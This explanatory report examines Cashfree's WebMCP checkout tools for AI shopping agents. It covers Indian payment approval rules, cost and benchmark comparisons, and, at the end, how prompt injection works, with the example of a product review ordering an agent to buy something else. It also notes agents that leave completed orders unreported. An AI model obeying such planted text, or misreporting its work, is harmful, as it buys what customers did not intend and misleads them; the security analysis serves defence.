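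Shopify doesn't offer its browser tools for sales between businesses, draft orders or checkouts that contain goods from another shop. The buyer has to complete these on the page. The tools also don't cover anything that a merchant's add-on apps have put into the checkout. They are meant for agents already working in the buyer's browser, and Shopify recommends its server tools to most developers because an agent that uses those doesn't depend on that browser.

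PayPal stops the agent earlier. For merchants on Store Sync, one of PayPal's merchant platforms, the agent searches for a product, prepares the cart and starts the checkout. The buyer then goes to PayPal to sign in, pick a card or account, review the transaction and approve it, so the agent never handles the buyer's identity or choice of account. This takes the buyer a little more effort than confirming an order at Shopify.

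Stripe has published less about its tools. On its *Agentic commerce* page, Stripe invites businesses to let browser agents such as Muse and Instinct buy directly from a Stripe Checkout page. It says that agents using WebMCP get through without a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, 98% of the time. An agent could easily stall at a CAPTCHA, and no description of a payment tool would help it get past one. The page doesn't name the tools or specify which call, if any, submits the payment.

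Stripe suggests using Link, its digital wallet, to get the customer's approval. The customer can approve the amount of each purchase, or approve a budget and let the agent spend within it. Link creates a new virtual card number for every purchase, and the service is so far available only in the US. A customer who has approved a budget may not be present when the agent pays, which goes further than anything Cashfree describes for its hosted checkout.

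Stripe also has a route that avoids the checkout page. In the design Stripe documents for retailers, the seller uploads a product catalogue, the agent creates a checkout on Stripe's servers, and Stripe returns the totals. After the customer confirms and the payment goes through, Stripe notifies the seller to send the goods. This route doesn't use WebMCP because it doesn't involve a browser.

Cashfree's division of work looks closest to PayPal's. In both, the agent does the preparation and the customer approves the payment somewhere the agent's tools don't reach. The main difference is that PayPal's tools also cover the search and the cart, while Cashfree's begin at the payment page.

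### Why merchants need no new code

Cashfree's hosted page includes the tools, so a shop that set up its payments years ago can receive an agent's order without changing its own code.

PayPal is doing something similar by adding WebMCP to its JavaScript SDK, a package of code that merchants load into their own pages. PayPal says merchants need "little to no development", and the feature is optional. Shopify turns its tools on for most storefronts, but merchants using its Hydrogen framework can turn them off by setting `webMcp` to false. Cashfree's product page doesn't mention an off switch, which a shop that would rather not sell to agents might want.

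A merchant may still need to change its own site to let agents through. Mastercard tells merchants that removing barriers to legitimate agents is one of their main tasks. If a grocery shop's bot filter blocks the agent at the product page, the agent never reaches Cashfree's checkout.

### When the checkout is inside the shop's page

Some shops show the payment form within their own page so that the customer never seems to leave. The form usually sits in a frame loaded from the payment company's site. A browser blocks tools in such a frame unless the shop adds `allow="tools"` to it.

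The payment company can still write the tools once, but every shop has to edit its own page before an agent can use them, despite the promise of no new code. Shopify has avoided the problem for now by registering no tools in its embedded checkout or in the checkouts that developers build into mobile apps.

The browser's strictness is justified. At a W3C meeting on 16 April, members of the Community Group discussed the risks of one site embedding another's tools. One member worried that a site could deliberately embed a page to confuse the agent. For instance, a fake grocery shop could put a real payment form next to a misleading description of the goods. Another member pointed out that agents will mix the tools from the frame and the page around it, and that neither site can control this. Farolino thought the embedded page should check who is embedding it.

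A payment company could follow that advice by keeping a list of each merchant's registered sites and offering tools only on those. The agent can take precautions too. Shopify tells agents to identify a tool by its window and origin as well as its name, so that they don't confuse two tools called `get_total`. agent-browser, a command-line program that agents use to operate a browser, labels each tool with the origin that will receive the inputs and marks tools that come from a different site than the main page. The label could help an agent notice that it was about to send a phone number to a company the customer had never heard of.

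Older payment pages may face another obstacle. In August, Chrome for Developers (2026) listed a requirement that pages be "origin-isolated". This rules out pages that use `document.domain`, an old setting that lets different parts of a company's site, such as shop.example and pay.shop.example, act as one. A payment company that still used the setting would have to stop using it before its tools would work, whether in a frame or on their own page.

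### Telling an agent's payment from a customer's

An agent that uses Cashfree's tools leaves a trace, either Chrome's `agentInvoked` mark on a submitted form or a call to a JavaScript tool. Cashfree says the browser marks an agent's actions, which fits form tools slightly better, but a company might well describe either kind of tool this way in a press statement.

The Angular team, which makes a Google framework for building web pages, tried an early preview of WebMCP and found that `agentInvoked` identified an agent only when the form was submitted. While the agent was filling in the fields, the page received none of the usual signals that someone was typing. The Community Group has since worked on two more signals, `toolactivated` and `toolcanceled`, and decided at a W3C meeting in March where in the page they should appear. These would let a page learn that an agent had started on a form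 and given up, which would surely be useful to a payments company.

A tool call shows that an agent was used, but not necessarily the customer's. According to Google's *Intent to Experiment*, the browser or the site itself can provide the agent, and browser extensions can also connect a language model to a page's tools. A developer testing the checkout with an extension would leave the same trace as a shopper's agent, though Cashfree can presumably filter out its own tests.

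The merchant can see any of this only if Cashfree records the call, attaches it to the order and passes it on. Cashfree hasn't said whether the information appears in the merchant's dashboard or in the message to the merchant's server. It also hasn't defined "agent-assisted". One agent might read the amount with a single call and leave the customer to choose the payment method and pay. Another might spend an hour comparing groceries and fill the cart, then leave the customer to complete the payment page by hand. A count based on tool calls would include the first purchase and miss the second, even though the second agent did far more work.

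It would also miss agents that click instead of calling tools, because the page runs the same code for them as for a person. A company can still look for signs of software in a visitor's behavior. Stripe's fraud system, Radar, uses how often transactions occur and how the agent acts. But such signs give only a probability, and a fast human with a password manager may look rather like a machine.

Signatures would be a more reliable way to identify agents. Shopify asks agents to sign their browser's requests with Web Bot Auth, a method by which automated software proves who operates it. The signature comes with the page request, so it can identify an agent whether the agent later calls tools or clicks. Unlike a tool call, it can also name the operator. But the agent has to cooperate, and one posing as a person won't sign. Cashfree has not said whether it reads these signatures.

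Merchants could misread the trend in Cashfree's figures as well as the total. If a popular agent switches from clicking to calling tools, Cashfree's count of agent-assisted payments will jump even though the same customers are buying the same groceries.

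## How the customer approves the payment under Indian rules

When a customer in India pays online, their bank releases the money only after checking proof that the instruction came from them, usually a UPI PIN, a one-time code or a bank login. Cashfree can request the ₹900 but cannot take it itself, so the payment cannot go through without the customer's approval, however the agent behaves. How well this approval protects the customer depends on the payment method and on what the customer can see when approving.

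### Paying with a UPI PIN

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI and connects the banks and apps that use it. For the grocery order, a UPI payment goes as follows:

1. The checkout passes the payee, the amount and a reference number to the customer's UPI app.
2. The app shows the recipient's name and the amount. Paytm's *How to authorize a UPI payment?* tells customers to review both.
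3. The customer enters their UPI PIN, which has four or six digits.
4. NPCI routes the request to the customer's bank. The bank validates the PIN and, as Paytm's *UPI Security Layers* explains, checks that the account has enough money.
5. The bank approves the payment and the money moves to the recipient's bank. For Cashfree, this means an escrow account, which holds customers' money separately until Cashfree pays the shops.
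6. The customer sees the result in the app and gets a text message from the bank. The result also reaches Cashfree, which notifies the shop's server.

A wrong PIN makes the payment fail, but a delay is harder to interpret. NPCI advises customers to contact their bank if they have no confirmation within an hour, so an agent shouldn't conclude after two minutes that the payment failed.

According to the Indian bank TGB, even BHIM, NPCI's own UPI app, does not store or read the PIN. Groww, an investment app, tells users that they will only ever enter the PIN on a UPI app's PIN page, and that using it always takes money from the account. An agent should therefore never need to ask for the PIN in a chat.

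In a phone's browser, Cashfree's hosted checkout shows icons for UPI apps, and tapping one opens the app with the payment ready. The agent and the UPI app are then on the same device, so the agent is kept from entering the PIN only if it is confined to the browser and cannot operate the UPI app. On a computer, the customer scans a QR code with a phone and enters the PIN there, so an agent that controls only the computer's browser cannot enter the PIN even if it knows it.

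UPI used to offer a third way, called Collect. The customer typed their UPI ID (an address such as name@bank) into the checkout, and a payment request appeared in their UPI app. This would have suited agents well, particularly those working in a cloud browser that the customer can't see, because the agent could have entered the ID and the request would have reached the customer's phone.

To reduce fraud, NPCI has withdrawn Collect for most payments to merchants. Razorpay dates the change to 28 February 2026. Cashfree has removed Collect from its hosted checkout on Android and desktop. It remains on iPhones until further notice, and for a few special cases such as applications for new shares. An agent in a desktop browser now has to show the customer a QR code instead.

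### Paying by card or through net banking

When a customer pays by card, the issuing bank usually texts them a one-time password (OTP), which they type into a page in the same browser.

The agent is also working in that browser. Cashfree's tools should not be available on the bank's page, but an agent that can click and type could still enter the code if it had access to it. The agent might get the code because some customers would probably paste it into the chat to save time, and some laptops display text messages from the owner's phone. A card payment can therefore lack the physical separation that protects a UPI payment on a computer.

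A passkey is harder for an agent to use without the customer. It is a secret cryptographic key stored on the customer's device, which asks for a fingerprint or face scan before using the key to sign a request from the bank or card network. There is no code to copy into a chat. Cashfree offers passkeys with Mastercard for card payments inside AI apps, but its description of the hosted checkout mentions only the UPI PIN.

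With net banking, the bank commonly asks for a one-time code on top of the login. A password manager may fill in the login details, in which case the agent lacks only the code.

Net banking also exposes more than the other methods, because a bank login can open a session with balances, past transactions and transfers to other people, while a UPI PIN approves only one payment. Customers can limit this exposure by pausing the agent before logging in and logging out before letting it continue.

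### What the Reserve Bank requires

*Reserve Bank of India (Authentication mechanisms for digital payment transactions) Directions, 2025* (2025) sets out the rules now in force, which cover all domestic digital payments, with some exemptions. RBI, the central bank, issued them in September 2025 and gave banks and payment companies until 1 April 2026 to comply.

The RBI requires at least two distinct authentication factors. A factor is something the customer has, knows or is, such as a phone, a PIN or a fingerprint. Unless the customer physically presents a card, the proof of at least one factor must be unique to the transaction. The factors must also be independent enough that a thief who obtains one cannot use it to defeat the other.

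A UPI PIN is something the customer knows, and it is the same for every payment, so it cannot be the factor that is unique to the transaction. That factor presumably comes from the UPI app on the customer's phone, which the customer has linked to their bank account through their mobile number. For a card payment, the unique factor is the one-time code.

Two-factor authentication was already in use before 2026. RBI notes that it had never prescribed a particular second factor and that the industry had mostly settled on codes sent by text message. The new directions encourage alternatives, which may gradually help with agents if banks adopt passkeys in place of codes that anyone can type.

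RBI lists six exemptions from the two-factor rule:

- small contactless card payments
- recurring payments after the first, under a mandate from the customer
- certain prepaid instruments, such as gift cards and transit cards
- electronic road tolls
- small digital payments in offline mode
- travel bookings with commercial or corporate cards

None of them is for AI agents, and an ordinary ₹900 card payment for groceries doesn't fit any of them. RBI also repealed a 2016 circular that had relaxed the requirement for some online card payments of up to ₹2,000, so the small amount doesn't exempt the payment.

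The offline exemption could matter, however, because UPI Lite relies on it. UPI Lite is a small balance in a UPI app that the customer can spend without a PIN. If the hosted checkout accepts it, a customer might approve a small order with a tap in the app. They would still have to act on their own phone, but Cashfree's promise that the shopper approves with a PIN would not be quite accurate for that payment.

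Purchases from foreign shops are another gap, because the two-factor rule does not apply to cross-border payments. RBI gave card issuers until 1 October 2026 to set up authentication for one-off online card payments abroad, but they need to use it only when the foreign merchant or its bank asks. An agent with a customer's card details may therefore face weaker checks at a foreign shop than on Cashfree's page.

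The customer's bank can also ask for more than two factors if a payment looks risky, based on signs such as location, device and past behaviour. A card payment from a cloud browser in another country could easily look risky. A UPI payment is less likely to, since the customer approves it on their usual phone.

### May an agent supply a factor?

RBI's directions do not mention AI agents, so how they apply to agents depends on how one reads the definitions. RBI defines authentication as confirming the credentials of "the customer who is originating the payment instruction". If an agent decides to buy something and enters a code the customer gave it for another purpose, it is hard to argue that the customer originated that payment.

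The case is less clear if the customer has asked for this exact order and reads the code out to the agent. The code is still the customer's credential, and the directions do not expressly require the customer to enter it personally. RBI lists a "software token" (a program that generates proof for the customer) as an example of a factor, but that example concerns the form of the credential, and it would be a stretch to read it as permission for an agent to approve payments.

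The bank can check that a code is correct but may not be able to tell who typed it. RBI Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. raised this problem in a speech that RBI published on 7 December, asking how a bank's monitoring could distinguish a payment the customer authorised from one an agent made with the customer's legitimate credentials. IANS's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) reports the question among several about agents that act for customers.

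For now, a cautious developer would have the customer, not the agent, enter every authentication factor. Groww also tells customers never to share a PIN, card security code or OTP with anyone. That advice wasn't written with shopping agents in mind, but a code that reaches an agent may also reach the company that runs it.

### Rules for Cashfree as a payment aggregator

A second set of rules, RBI's *Master Direction on Regulation of Payment Aggregator (PA)* (2025), governs the company that runs the checkout. The direction took effect in September 2025, and several of its requirements affect what an agent's customer can rely on.

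Cashfree may collect money only for merchants it has a contract with. It has to verify their identity, check their background and monitor whether their later transactions fit their business. For merchants it already had before 2026, the deadline to meet the new standard was 15 September 2026. These checks make an entirely fake shop less likely to reach the checkout, but they don't establish that a real shop has described its rice correctly.

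Cashfree must also make sure that the merchant's name is properly recorded for every transaction. The customer's money goes first to Cashfree, as the aggregator, so an approval screen that named only Cashfree would be of little use. But a shop's registered name may differ greatly from the brand on its website.

The rules also require any charge beyond the price of the goods to be "distinctly displayed to the payer" before the transaction. In the grocery example, the customer should be able to see the ₹50 delivery charge as well as the ₹900 total. But a customer who has left the page to an agent might see nothing until a ₹900 payment request appears in the UPI app. RBI doesn't address whether it is enough to show the charge on a page that only the agent reads. Having the tool return the charges separately and the agent repeat them to the customer would at least serve the purpose of the rule.

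RBI also bars aggregators from capping the transaction amount for a particular payment mode, and leaves such limits to the customer's bank. Cashfree might therefore have trouble setting a lower UPI limit for agent-assisted orders, although the rule wasn't written with agents in mind. Cashfree also cannot let customers authenticate an online card payment with an ATM PIN.

The aggregator must have a process for handling payment disputes. Refunds normally return to the original payment method, and a payer who asks for a different destination can choose only one of their own accounts, so an agent should not be able to have a refund sent to somebody else's.

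RBI has continued to tighten its rules for non-bank payment operators. On the day Cashfree launched its feature, *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities* (Kawale, 2026) reported a consolidated cybersecurity rulebook for them, with annual system audits. These rules concern the companies' systems more than the customer's approval.

### What the approval screen leaves out

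The UPI app asks the customer to approve a payment to a named recipient. It doesn't ask them to approve a shopping cart. The difference becomes clear if the agent has made a mistake earlier in the order:

| Problem with the order | Can the customer spot it from the payee and amount? |
|---|---|
| The total is ₹1,900 instead of ₹900 | Yes, if they remember the agreed price |
| The order is from the wrong shop | Perhaps, if they recognise the payee's name |
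| The total includes an unexpected ₹50 charge | Only if they know what the total should be |
| The cart has the wrong brand or size at the same price | No |
| The groceries are going to an old address | No |
| The shop doesn't accept returns | No |

The amount is the more useful of the two details because the customer can often spot a wrong product by its price. But if the customer asked for "groceries for the week" without naming a total, they may have nothing to compare the amount with.

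India's fraud figures show that customers can correctly approve payments they should not make. In *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), RBI, the central bank, counts about 2.8 million reported digital payment frauds in 2025, worth ₹22,931 crore (about ₹229 billion). It describes frauds from account takeover as negligible. In most cases, the victims were deceived into starting and authenticating the payment themselves. Two-factor authentication appears to work well against a stranger trying to use the account, but it does much less to protect an account holder who has been deceived.

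These figures don't measure the risk at Cashfree's checkout. RBI is mainly worried about transfers to other people's accounts, and it notes that merchant payments are also protected by checks on the merchant and by chargebacks, which let a customer dispute a payment after making it. But a customer who relies on an agent's description of a cart is vulnerable in a similar way, because they can enter their PIN correctly and still approve an order they didn't intend.

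The obvious remedy is to show the customer the order before the UPI app opens. The agent could list the items, sizes, delivery address, return terms and total in its chat, but an agent that got the order wrong may repeat the mistake there. The shop's order page is a better place to check because it shows what the shop has recorded. Cashfree's page may not have enough information for this, because a payment doesn't require details such as the size of a bag of rice.

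RBI is considering further controls, but few would help if an agent buys the wrong item. Its April discussion paper proposed a one-hour delay for transfers of ₹10,000 or more, during which the payer could cancel, but the delay would not apply to merchant payments. A draft from 23 November would let customers set their own limits, turn off individual payment channels or block all new outgoing payments with one tap, as MK reports in *Banks must offer 'Stop Switch', trusted-person check to curb payment fraud*.

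Such limits could help someone who uses a shopping agent. A customer could cap each UPI payment at ₹2,000 and turn off net banking, which would limit the loss from some mistakes even if they approved a payment without looking. Turning a channel back on would require authentication at least as strong as turning it off. The draft is open for comment until 14 December, and RBI proposes that these controls apply from July 2027.

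### Approval by the bank and confirmation on the page

A page can also ask the customer to confirm an order, but an agent that can click may press "confirm" for them. The UPI PIN is a different kind of safeguard, because the bank refuses the payment if the customer does not enter it. Cashfree's announcement could easily leave readers thinking the two are the same. WebMCP's `consequentialHint` and the unfinished `requestUserInteraction` are also ways to ask for confirmation, and neither replaces the bank's check.

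In Shopify's checkout, the agent places the order once the buyer has confirmed it. If the buyer has a saved card and the bank asks for no further proof, that confirmation may be the last step before the charge. When an Indian customer pays an Indian shop, the bank also checks the payment, however the checkout is designed.

Even a check enforced by the bank is only as good as the barriers that keep the credential out of the agent's reach. The comparison below is inferred from how each method works and assumes that the agent controls the browser but not the rest of the device.

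| Payment method | Where the customer approves | What the agent would need to approve alone |
|---|---|---|
| UPI on a computer | In an app on their phone | The phone and the PIN |
| UPI on a phone | In another app on the same phone | Access to that app and the PIN |
| Card with OTP | Usually on a page in the browser | The code |
| Card with passkey | In a prompt from their device | The customer's fingerprint or face |
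| Net banking | On the bank's site in the browser | The login details and any code |

UPI is a sensible method for Cashfree to put first because it is popular and, when the customer is using a computer, it gives them a second screen that the agent can't alter. If the agent misreads a ₹900 total as ₹90, the customer's phone will still show ₹900.

### Can the AI start, change or confirm a payment?

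Cashfree promises that the AI cannot start, change or confirm a payment "on its own", but the promise is stronger for some of these actions than for others.

"Confirm" is the easiest to defend. Confirming a UPI payment means entering the PIN, and a browser agent can't do that on the customer's phone. The claim is weaker for a card payment with an OTP, because an agent that has the code could complete the payment. Cashfree could reply that the agent would not be acting "on its own" because the customer gave it the code, but the customer may not have understood what the code would approve.

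The word "start" is accurate only if bringing up the QR code doesn't count as starting a payment, although Cashfree's system may well record a payment attempt at that point. Starting a payment would then mean giving the bank an instruction to act on. That definition is fair and close to RBI's idea of the customer originating the payment, but a shopper reading the product page would have to guess it.

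The agent probably can't alter the amount on the payment page, but it can change the payment method, and it may have chosen everything in the cart before the order existed. It can therefore greatly influence how much the customer pays without changing the amount on that page.

Cashfree logs a signal of the user's approval but doesn't explain what that signal is. If it is the bank's response after a correct PIN, it is good evidence that someone with the customer's phone and PIN approved that amount. A click on the checkout page would be much weaker evidence, because an agent might have made it. Neither would show that the customer had seen the items or the delivery address. A useful record for a dispute would also include the items, the address and whatever the agent told the customer before asking for approval.

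The same product page advertises payments that customers "approve once" and an agent makes later within that approval. The promise can cover those products only if "on its own" means without any earlier permission. *Cashfree's AI bill payments* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) describes one form of earlier permission, the spending limits in the company's new wallet. Cashfree describes a stricter process for the hosted checkout, where the shopper enters a PIN for that specific payment.

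## What defined actions save in cost, time and failed attempts

A language model keeps nothing from one step to the next, so an agent's software normally resends the whole history at every step. When an agent clicks through a checkout, that history includes every page or screenshot it has already looked at. Tools can shorten the history because the agent usually needs fewer steps and a tool returns much less text than a page contains.

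### How the tokens add up

Suppose the agent's instructions take b tokens and each step adds s tokens of new material. The first step sends b + s tokens, the second sends b + 2s, and so on. Over n steps, the model receives this many input tokens:

nb + sn(n + 1)/2

The second part, the cost of repeated history, grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps almost quadruples it. The table applies the formula to a checkout, using invented numbers.

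| Hypothetical checkout | Clicking through the page | Calling tools |
|---|---|---|
| Steps (n) | 12 | 5 |
| Fixed instructions (b) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| New tokens per step (s) | 1,500 | 300 |
| Instructions, resent each time | 36,000 | 15,000 |
| New material and history | 117,000 | 4,500 |
| **Total input tokens** | **153,000** | **19,500** |

Tools save 87 per cent here, mostly because the agent takes fewer steps. If the agent still clicked but took only five steps, the total would fall to 37,500. The shorter results save another 18,000.

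Real agents show the same growth. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, found that the tokens sent to the model rose five- to eightfold from its easiest to its hardest tasks. It attributes the increase to longer runs and the history that builds up during them.

### What changes the bill in practice

The formula gives every token the same price, but model companies often charge much less for recently processed text that has been cached, or stored for reuse. Ranger's *The Hidden Cost of Fewer Tokens* lists Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 at $3 per million ordinary input tokens, $3.75 per million to cache them and $0.30 per million to read them from the cache.

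At those prices, the 12 clicks in the example cost about 46 cents without caching and 12 cents with it. The five tool calls cost about 6 cents without caching and 2 cents with it. Tools are still more than 80 per cent cheaper with caching, but the saving per checkout drops from 40 cents to 10.

The formula also omits output tokens, the text the model writes. These cost five times as much as ordinary input at the prices listed by Ranger, which uses AI agents to test software. An agent that takes more steps usually writes more, as Ranger found when it compared two ways of operating a browser. One returned an outline of the page after every action, while the other saved the outline to a file that the agent had to open separately.

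In the simpler of two test scenarios, the second method ended with less than half as many tokens in the model's context as the first. But the agent needed about 40 calls instead of 14 and took 240 seconds instead of 92. In sample runs, the second method also cost more, at 54 cents compared with 39 cents for the first.

Neither method used WebMCP, but badly designed checkout tools could cause the same problem. If Cashfree's tool for choosing UPI returned only "done", the agent might need another call or a screenshot to check whether the QR code had appeared.

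Tool descriptions also use tokens. If they added 1,000 tokens to each of the five calls in the example, the total would rise from 19,500 to 24,500. That increase is small for a page with a handful of tools, but it would be larger on the websites that offer hundreds.

*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems that gave web agents tools in addition to clicking. Token use generally rose in all three, most of all in the system with an average of 437 tools per website. Even the system with about eight tools per site used more tokens, although its agents took fewer steps. The paper described WebMCP but did not test it. The results still matter for checkouts, because an agent that calls tools and also keeps studying the page may use tokens on both.

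Finally, most orders start before the payment page, and those earlier steps reduce the percentage saved. Suppose the agent first clicked through 12 steps in the grocery shop, in the same conversation and with the same 1,500 tokens per step. It would resend 18,000 tokens of shopping history with every checkout step. Clicking through the checkout would use 369,000 tokens and calling tools 109,500, so the saving at the checkout would fall from 87 to 70 per cent. The saving for the whole order would be about 50 per cent. An agent that deletes or summarises old pages would use fewer tokens in either case.

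### Figures from companies that offer the tools

Cashfree said WebMCP could cut the tokens used in a checkout by more than 40 per cent, according to Business Standard, but published no method with the claim. Neither the Business Standard report nor the few lines on Cashfree's product page give the model, the agent or the number of runs. "Could" also leaves it unclear whether Cashfree measured the saving or estimated it.

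The claimed saving is smaller than the 87 per cent in the example, and a short payment page might explain it. An agent on Cashfree's page may have little more to do than read the amount, choose UPI and bring up the code. Under the formula, three clicks at 1,500 tokens each would use 18,000 tokens, while three tool calls at 300 tokens each would use 10,800, which is 40 per cent less for the same number of steps. The figure is therefore plausible, but a developer can't use it to predict a bill without knowing what Cashfree compared.

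In a test PayPal published in September, an AI assistant bought the same gift card in a PayPal test shop with WebMCP turned on and off. With WebMCP on, it needed three tool calls instead of more than 30 steps on the page. Running the model cost about 4.6 times less, and the median purchase took about half as long.

With the token sizes from the example, 30 clicks would cost about 73 times as much as three tool calls, or about 24 times as much with caching. PayPal measured a ratio of only 4.6. Its agent may have discarded old pages or read much shorter ones, and the tools may have returned more than 300 tokens. The formula helps explain why the cost grows, but it is a poor way to forecast how much a particular agent will save.

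PayPal calls its results directional and says they come from a small sandbox test. It doesn't give the number of runs or a success rate. A gift card is also an easy purchase, because nobody has to choose a size and there is usually nothing to deliver.

Shopify reported its own checkout benchmark on 1 December. WebMCP took 10.3 seconds per attempt, compared with 27.4 seconds for browser automation, and cost 58 per cent less. WebMCP succeeded in all 60 attempts and browser automation in 56 of 60.

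The difference in success may be due to chance. If the two methods were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly one test out of eight (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p-value of about 0.12). Even with a true failure rate of almost 5 per cent, the tools could succeed sixty times in a row by luck. The saving in time is more convincing because it is so large, though it would help to know how much the individual attempts varied.

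| | What the company compared | Cost or tokens | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashfree | Not described | Over 40% fewer tokens | Not given | Not given |
| PayPal | One gift-card purchase in a test shop | About 78% lower model cost | About half | Not given |
| Shopify | A checkout, 60 attempts with each method | 58% lower cost | 10.3 s against 27.4 s | 60 of 60 against 56 of 60 |

These percentages don't support a ranking of the companies, because the tasks differ and the agents and models probably do too. All three companies also offer the feature they measured. A company can report accurate numbers and still favor its own tools by choosing a task they handle well or comparing them with a weak browser agent.

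### Tests by other groups

The largest public test of WebMCP so far is nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run*, from August 2026. It tested ten combinations of model and method on 49 tasks across eight websites, in 2,352 runs. WebMCP agents succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts, and agents using the other interfaces in 84 to 94 per cent. At the median, WebMCP was 3 to 11 times cheaper and 3 to 4 times faster.

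WebMCP's tools saved a larger share of tokens on longer tasks, as the formula would predict. Browser methods used 5.9 times as many tokens as WebMCP for questions that took one or two steps, and 15.1 times as many for transactions of 8 to 15 steps.

But WebMCP failed in all 21 runs of the only task that involved buying something from a shop, while other methods succeeded in 14 of 27 runs. The agent had to put a black T-shirt in the cart and check out as a guest with a test payment method. All but four of the benchmark's WebMCP failures were on this task. nekuda does not explain them, but they affected agents built on Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so the fault was probably in the shop's tools or the test set-up rather than in one model.

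It also shows how an average cost can mislead, since a merchant would prefer an expensive agent that completes purchases to a cheap one that fails. The GPT agent with WebMCP spent about 1.6 cents on each failed purchase, while the GPT agent that worked from screenshots spent 28 cents and succeeded in all six attempts.

Agents did much better on other transactions. Every agent registered two people for an event, which took the GPT agent 10 seconds with WebMCP and 47 seconds with screenshots. WebMCP tools can therefore handle a form with several fields, but no agent in the benchmark used them to complete a shop's checkout.

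nekuda is not a payment company reporting on its own checkout, but it does have an interest in the standard. Ora's *nekuda.ai WebMCP audit* found a tool on nekuda's site that answers questions about its WebMCP plugin.

Academic evidence is less directly comparable to Cashfree's case. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compared agents that browsed with agents that used tools on an MCP server, using four simulated shops, 91 tasks and four models. The agents averaged 241,000 tokens and 291 seconds per task when they browsed, and 140,000 tokens and 62 seconds with MCP. None of the agents used caching.

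The 15 tasks that involved carts and checkouts gave a less flattering result:

| Model | Tokens, browsing | Tokens, MCP | Completed, browsing | Completed, MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 124,782 | 45,714 | 100% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 182,320 | 193,062 | 67% | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 149,165 | 289,448 | 53% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 196,076 | 182,728 | 87% | 93% |

Tools raised the completion rate for three of the four models but used more tokens with two of them. Steiner and colleagues attribute the extra tokens to searches that agents ran before adding anything to a cart. The task often gave agents a product's web address, but the tool required a product number, so they had to look up the number. Cashfree's page should avoid these searches because the order already exists when the agent arrives. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones might search less.

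### Will cheaper models make the tools unnecessary?

Browser automation is already cheap with some models. *WebPageBench* (2026) tested web agents on 152 tasks in September. A small OpenAI model that read the page's code scored 0.704 for $3.23 in total, or about two cents per task. The most expensive run cost $76.08 and scored 0.500.

If prices keep falling, the percentage saved may stay the same while the amount of money becomes trivial. In nekuda's benchmark, a Gemini agent had a median cost of 2 cents per task with screenshots and 0.4 cents with WebMCP. That is an 80% saving, but a customer would hardly notice 1.6 cents on a grocery order, while a company that runs millions of agent tasks would notice the total.

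Agents may also learn to use pages more efficiently. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues describe an agent that writes code to control the browser instead of choosing one click at a time, which leaves it with a program it can reuse. A hosted checkout would suit this approach because thousands of shops share the same page, so one program could work for all of them. But if Cashfree redesigned the page, the program might break and the agent would have to write a new one.

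A more capable model doesn't necessarily finish browsing tasks faster. In the Mannheim tests by Steiner and colleagues, agents that browsed with GPT-5 averaged 522 seconds per task, compared with 92 seconds for the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5 wrote more reasoning before it acted.

Shopify expects browser agents to improve but argues that people shouldn't need a frontier model, one of the most capable and expensive, just to browse the web. Tools might allow a simpler model to do the job, perhaps one running on the customer's own device.

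Lou and colleagues provide some support for this. On one set of web tasks, tools written by people raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 19.3 to 38.9 per cent, slightly above the 36.5 per cent that GPT-5 achieved without them. The even smaller GPT-5 nano improved from 10.1 to 22.5 per cent. A small model with good tools can therefore match a larger one that has to click, at least on some tasks, but these success rates are still too low for a shop's checkout.

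The cheap run in *WebPageBench* weakens Shopify's argument a little, because the agent in that run clicked through pages without a frontier model. But it still failed almost 30 per cent of its tasks. As prices fall, reducing failures may become a better reason to offer tools than reducing token costs.

### Do more orders end in payment?

Cashfree has given no figure for its claim that agents' orders are more likely to end in payment. Benchmarks can't settle the question because they test whether an agent finishes a task, without a customer who has to approve the payment. A real order can also fail because the customer sees ₹900 in the UPI app and changes their mind, or never picks up the phone.

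The time customers take to approve an order also limits how much tools can speed up checkout. If Shopify's timings applied to the grocery order and the customer took 30 seconds to approve it, checkout would take about 40 seconds with tools and 57 without. Tools would cut the total time by 30 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the agent's part alone.

A failed attempt is not always a lost sale, because a customer whose agent gets stuck may finish the payment by hand. Agents can also succeed without saying so. In WebPageBench, some screenshot agents did not report finishing between one in nine and one in four of the tasks they had completed. A shopping agent that did this might leave the customer believing that an order had failed when it had gone through. Completed payments in the merchant's records are therefore a better measure than the agent's report.

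PayPal and Shopify give no sales figures with their benchmarks. Stripe's 98 per cent figure for avoiding CAPTCHAs doesn't show how many customers went on to pay.

Cashfree controls the hosted page, so it could find out by offering the tools on a random half of all checkouts and comparing how many in each half end in payment. It would have to count every checkout, including those without a tool call.

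The test would need a lot of traffic. If agents handle 1 per cent of checkouts and tools raise their completion rate by seven percentage points, about the gap in Shopify's benchmark, the overall rate would rise by only 0.07 points. If about 70 per cent of checkouts normally end in payment, Cashfree would need roughly seven million checkouts in each half of the test to detect that change reliably. It would need far fewer if it included only browsers that support WebMCP, where agents should make up a larger share of visits.

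## Attacks and mistakes that defined actions leave possible

An agent can get through a checkout quickly and still buy the wrong thing, either because someone tampered with what it reads or because it made a mistake. Defined actions prevent some errors by giving the agent labelled values instead of a screen to interpret, but they also give it more text to rely on.

### Why planted text can redirect an agent

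Prompt injection is text planted in content an AI agent reads, meant to make it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a language model might obey a product review that orders it to buy something else, though a person would ignore it. This can happen because the model receives the customer's request, the page and the results of its tools as one long sequence of tokens. It lacks the barrier that ordinary programs can use to keep data, such as a customer's name, from running as a command.

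Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and this usually works. But a model's responses are probabilistic, and an attacker can keep trying new wording. Chrome (2026) tells agent developers that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI has conceded the problem may never be fully solved.

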